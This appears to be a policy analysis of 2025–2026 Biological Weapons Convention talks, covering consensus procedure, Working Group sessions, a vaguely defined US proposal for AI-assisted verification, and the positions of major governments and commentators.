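Helping other countries write their CBMs would probably cause the least trouble. But participation is already growing without AI. According to CBW Events, countries had submitted 117 reports for 2025 by 9 December, making it the sixth record year in a row. A further rise after the United States handed out software would therefore be weak evidence that the software had helped.

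New duties are harder to agree on, although several delegations said in August 2025 that they would like to make CBMs mandatory. An international analysis unit would need staff as well as permission. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegates agreed on a paragraph about expanding the ISU's role but left the staff numbers blank. The reforms under discussion in August 2025 would have cost an estimated two to three times the treaty's current budget, not including any verification.

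### How one government can stop the rest

The Working Group takes a decision only if no delegation objects. Its chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, marks a paragraph of the draft report yellow when delegates agree on it in informal talks and green when they confirm it in a formal meeting. Even the green text is provisional, since no state has to stand by it unless the group adopts the whole report, and a government that has accepted every paragraph over four years can still refuse the report at the end. The review conference, which by custom also decides by consensus, can then reopen the wording.

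A delegation can also block progress without refusing anything. It can propose amendments until time runs out, or object to the rules of procedure that a meeting has to adopt before it can discuss substance. In the December 2025 talks, Russia spoke more often than any other country. Richard Guthrie, who attended for CBW Events, could not tell whether the Russians wanted a better text or were trying to use up the time.

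At that session, Canada suggested that an amendment should fail if only its proposer supported it, and Meyer adopted the practice. "Consensus here is not a veto," he had told delegates, reminding them that they were not in the Security Council. This kept amendments without wider support out of the draft, but any delegation could still refuse to accept the final report.

The United States has benefited from the consensus rule too. The protocol talks of the 1990s also required consensus, so the US refusal in 2001 ended them even though other delegations wanted to continue.

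The treaty contains a way around a single objector. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it, but it binds only those that have. A majority could therefore create inspections for itself, but if Russia, China or the United States stayed outside, the system would miss the countries that its members most wanted to check.

### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

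The 2022 review conference asked the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group missed that target and needed three more sessions in 2026.

| Meeting | Outcome | Text provisionally agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group, 8–12 December 2025 | No final report | About half |
| States parties, 15 December 2025 | Procedural decisions only | n/a |
| Working Group, 9–13 February 2026 | No final report | 75% |
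| Working Group, 17–21 August 2026 | No final report | 93.5% |
| Working Group, 7–11 December 2026 | In session | n/a |
| States parties, 14–16 December 2026 | Still to come | n/a |

In December 2025 the group had five days to work through a 29-page draft, and it ran out of time. It had reached page 8 by the end of the second day, and it advanced about a page and a half on the third. When the session closed on Friday, delegates were starting page 21 and had not finished with many of the earlier paragraphs.

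The annual meeting of states parties followed on Monday 15 December. Its draft report says it was planned to run until 17 December, but it closed on the first day. Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years, about how observers such as non-governmental organisations could take part, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The chair suspended the meeting for 20 minutes to look for a compromise. After 90 minutes she announced that the meeting would deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia.

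The February session was an extra one, and the group gave up a week of its August meeting to make up for it. Meyer limited speakers to three minutes on any paragraph, and two minutes if they spoke again. The text had grown out of more than two years of discussion, but the Russian delegation described the week as a "first reading". Meyer firmly disagreed. At the close of the session, he warned that what remained "may be the most difficult parts".

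The opening of the August session suggests he was right. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates refusing to confirm paragraphs that they or their colleagues had already accepted in informal talks. "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," Meyer told them. The talks went better once he divided the disputes among small groups that met in private. But he had also set aside some of the worst disputes, including how far later bodies should have to decide by consensus and what powers the annual meeting should have. The figure of 93.5 per cent therefore makes the group look closer to agreement than it was.

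According to the United Nations transcript, Meyer had to reserve part of the last three hours on the final afternoon for adopting a report on procedure. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, said he was still optimistic but warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding" and four years of work might be lost.

According to The Brussels Times, Guterres said in his message to the December 2026 session that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

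The next review conference is due in 2027, and the states parties are supposed to choose its dates at their meeting from 14 to 16 December. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in December 2025 that if the group missed its deadline, governments would probably not begin carrying out its recommendations until 2028.

### A new group to discuss verification

The draft report would only create another working group, open to every party, to discuss a verification system. By February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the 2027 conference should set up this group. It would consider the political, technical, legal and financial sides of possible measures, and would meet for 20 days a year, or 80 days before the following review conference in 2032. Under Guthrie's hopeful timetable, real negotiations would start after that.

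This does not fit DiNanno's promise of an AI verification system "in the very near term". If the United States keeps to its own timetable, it will have a national system, perhaps with some volunteers, years before the parties decide what they mean by verification.

One of the main disputes was over the new group's scope. In February the United States proposed that the group concentrate on Article I, which bans biological weapons, and Article II, which requires parties to destroy any they already have or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations objected. Some wanted to verify "all provisions of the Convention", by which they mainly meant the promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X. Others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as Article III's ban on helping anyone else to make biological weapons.

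The American position is defensible, because an inspector can look for a forbidden weapon, but it is hard to imagine an inspector establishing that a country has shared too little equipment. However, the proposal fits badly with DiNanno's own list of uses for AI. The list includes DNA screening, which he had connected with Articles IV and X, so a group confined to Articles I and II would have no reason to discuss it.

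In August, a small negotiating group led by a Dutch diplomat found a compromise using wording from Article I, and delegates accepted almost all of the remaining text on what the new group might cover. The United States and the states that wanted a wider scope both made some concessions, which they had not done in February.

They had more trouble with the words "legally binding". The 2022 conference had used the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" to avoid deciding the question in advance. Some delegations say a verification system without legal force cannot work. Others accept that its core has to be binding but think voluntary measures could usefully supplement it. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase, which was still causing difficulty three days later.

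This dispute affects the AI proposal because governments could analyse public data voluntarily, and the United States has proposed no new legal duty to go with it. A government that wants binding inspections may see the American offer as a substitute for them and refuse it for that reason, even if the software works well.

### What the other governments want

Russia quickly called Trump's proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel. There was no text to sign, so the praise committed it to nothing. Russia has long said that it wants a binding protocol, and it also wants its accusations about American-backed laboratories investigated. It can therefore welcome verification in general and still obstruct a particular meeting, as it did less than three months after the speech, when it reduced the meeting of states parties to one day.

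It is also hard to know what would satisfy Russia. Guthrie wrote in August 2025 that Iran's objections had long been about substance, whereas Russia seemed to use procedure to prevent discussion. A year later he again named these two countries as the objectors. Their ministers had met a week before the August 2026 session and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

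In a policy paper on arms control on 27 November 2025, two months after Trump's speech, China called for "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". The United States rejected a similar protocol in 2001. The passage about the BWC that CBW Events quotes from the paper does not mention AI.

The United States and China have also moved further apart on smaller matters. In 2022 the United States wanted the parties to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, which are named after a Chinese city and set out principles for responsible conduct by scientists. In December 2025 it refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed them, and in August 2026 it tried to delete the sentence that mentioned them. China had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and said it could accept nothing weaker. If the two governments cannot agree on wording about a voluntary code of conduct,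 they will struggle to agree on software that analyses each other's laboratories.

Trump and Xi Jinping met on 24 September 2026. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, by Nathan Paxton, published that day, urged them to start work on AI and biological weapons. It is unclear whether they did.

Paxton mainly argues that governments tend to assume the worst of their rivals, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If the United States pulls far ahead in AI and keeps the technology from China, China might grow more suspicious of American intentions on biological weapons too. Paxton was writing about AI in general, but the argument applies fairly strongly to verification. An American system that searches Chinese records using technology China is not allowed to have could look to Beijing like an intelligence programme.

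The European Union has for years described verification as a central part of disarmament, while accepting that there is no consensus on how to do it for biology. It submitted papers on compliance to the Working Group in 2023 and 2024. Together with five governments, it paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the talks in August 2026. Its most visible dispute with the United States that week was over a proposed cooperation fund. The United States objected to letting donors that are not states parties, such as the EU, contribute to the fund. The Netherlands said that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

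The Non-Aligned Movement, some 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly called for negotiations to resume on a binding protocol that covers every article. Some members push harder than others. Iran insists that the working group treat every topic in its mandate equally, and wants to keep open sources out of the ISU's work, which would exclude most of what an AI system could usefully search. India proposed in August that any verification arrangements apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". An AI system that mostly flagged countries with a lot of public data would have difficulty meeting that standard, as would one whose owner exempted its own defence laboratories.

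These positions are mostly about verification in general. Governments have said little in public about the AI proposal itself. According to The Trench, the proposal drew only a few commentaries, and this lack of response probably prompted the American side event in Geneva.

### Is there a proposal to discuss?

Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher, argues on his blog, The Trench, that the United States has not proposed a way to verify anything. After Trump's speech, he waited for a concept note, working paper or official statement that developed the idea. He got only the side event, where DiNanno barely connected his remarks about verification to those about AI. A diplomat who had attended an earlier American briefing told Zanders that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but had no concrete vision. Zanders also noted that the passage in Trump's speech came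 just before an attack on the UN, which was odd for an invitation to other countries to work together.

Fluegel, writing eleven days before the side event, thought experts were paying too much attention to such details. He agreed that AI could not solve the verification problem by itself. But he saw that Trump, who distrusts international organisations, was taking an interest in this treaty, and he wanted diplomats to use that interest before it faded. He thought they should first refer to Trump's speech at the December meetings, to draw the administration into a conversation, and then offer it projects that suited its own aims, such as exporting American AI to poorer countries.

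Events in 2026 have mostly supported Zanders. The United States did not explain its system in a working paper in December 2025, and when the August 2026 session opened, the only paper submitted was an Iranian one about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The lack of a US paper is telling because the United States had given the Working Group one on compliance and verification in 2023, under the previous administration. Testifying in March, DiNanno promised the system sooner but did not describe it any better.

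Zanders's case is weaker on one point. The US delegation at the negotiations proposed focusing on Articles I and II, which was at least a view about what verification should cover, although the proposal did not mention AI.

Fluegel was right that the United States would take part. It sent an under secretary to Geneva, kept negotiating the mandate of a group on verification, and did not block the text as it had in 2001. But his claim that Trump's speech would bring this about is doubtful. The United States had already accepted verification as a topic in 2022, and in 2024 it was one of 39 countries that supported a special conference to speed up other reforms. Since the speech, its delegation has, if anything, become more demanding. In August 2026 it was the only one that would not join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of a scientific panel.

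Fluegel's case also relied on Russia's warm words, which he counted as a positive signal from a frequent obstructor. Russia did not keep up that tone through the December meeting. He had also warned that without quick follow-up the administration might lose interest or move to another forum. The administration has not publicly dropped the idea, but it has done little with it in Geneva.

Fluegel's advice is still reasonable because following it would take little effort. Another state could submit a short paper asking the United States to try its software on the CBMs of a few states that volunteer. The parties would finally have something specific to assess if the United States agreed, and diplomats could stop planning around the speech if it declined.

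### Lewis's case against big agreements

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) doubts that governments can negotiate anything useful about AI and biological weapons at present. He was responding to calls for an agreement to stop people from using AI to make such weapons, rather than to Trump's proposal, but his conditions for success would apply to both. The governments must see the same danger and agree that they need to act, and there must not be too many of them.

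He thinks the first two conditions are missing. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into decades of arms control, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. China has expressed concern about AI's use in weapons but seems to believe it can manage the risk without slowing down. It might also negotiate mainly to hold the United States back. According to Lewis, China was careful in earlier talks on conventional arms to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and left out its own.

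On the third condition, Lewis wants to keep the talks away from the UN because each additional participant makes agreement harder. If each state had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing a text, three states would all agree to it 97 per cent of the time, and 189 states only 15 per cent of the time. But objections in the Working Group have not been spread evenly across states. Guthrie reports that the great majority of delegations support the package and that Russia and Iran have raised most of the objections. Smaller talks among the major powers would still include Russia.

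History gives some support to both sides. The BWC began much as Lewis recommends, with the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a text in 1971 before the other negotiators adopted it. But that text did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it. The reciprocal visits of the 1990s lapsed even though they involved only three countries.

Lewis also warns about judging a site from a distance. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan based on satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis says the United States suspected biological weapons, but its claim at the time was about an ingredient of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The example still supports his warning, because the United States acted on thin evidence without visiting the site, and critics have disputed that evidence ever since. An AI system could have assembled the same evidence faster and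 made the mistake easier to repeat.

Nobody at NTI or UNIDIR seems to have answered Lewis directly, but both organisations published more hopeful pieces that autumn. On 1 September, the day after his article appeared, NTI reported that the small groups in Geneva had made measurable progress, particularly on a new scientific advisory body. It admitted that export controls were still deeply contested and that the progress might not be enough to finish on time. This is decent evidence that 189 countries can agree on advice and paperwork, though Lewis could fairly answer that none of it obliges anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors.

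*UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes UNIDIR discussions that ranged from scientific advice to practical tools. Officials can explore an idea in such meetings without anyone having to agree to a text. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including those to agriculture and military equipment as well as those that involve AI. This scope fits the danger, since a weapon against wheat is also illegal, but it makes Lewis's problem worse because a longer agenda gives reluctant governments more to object to.

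If the December session fails, some governments may go elsewhere. In August, Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum would serve them better, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol. It has no equivalent of Article X, so the parties would not have to balance every security measure with one on cooperation. They could use it to improve investigations of alleged attacks, where AI could help to analyse samples. But the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would provide no basis for checking a laboratory that had never released anything.
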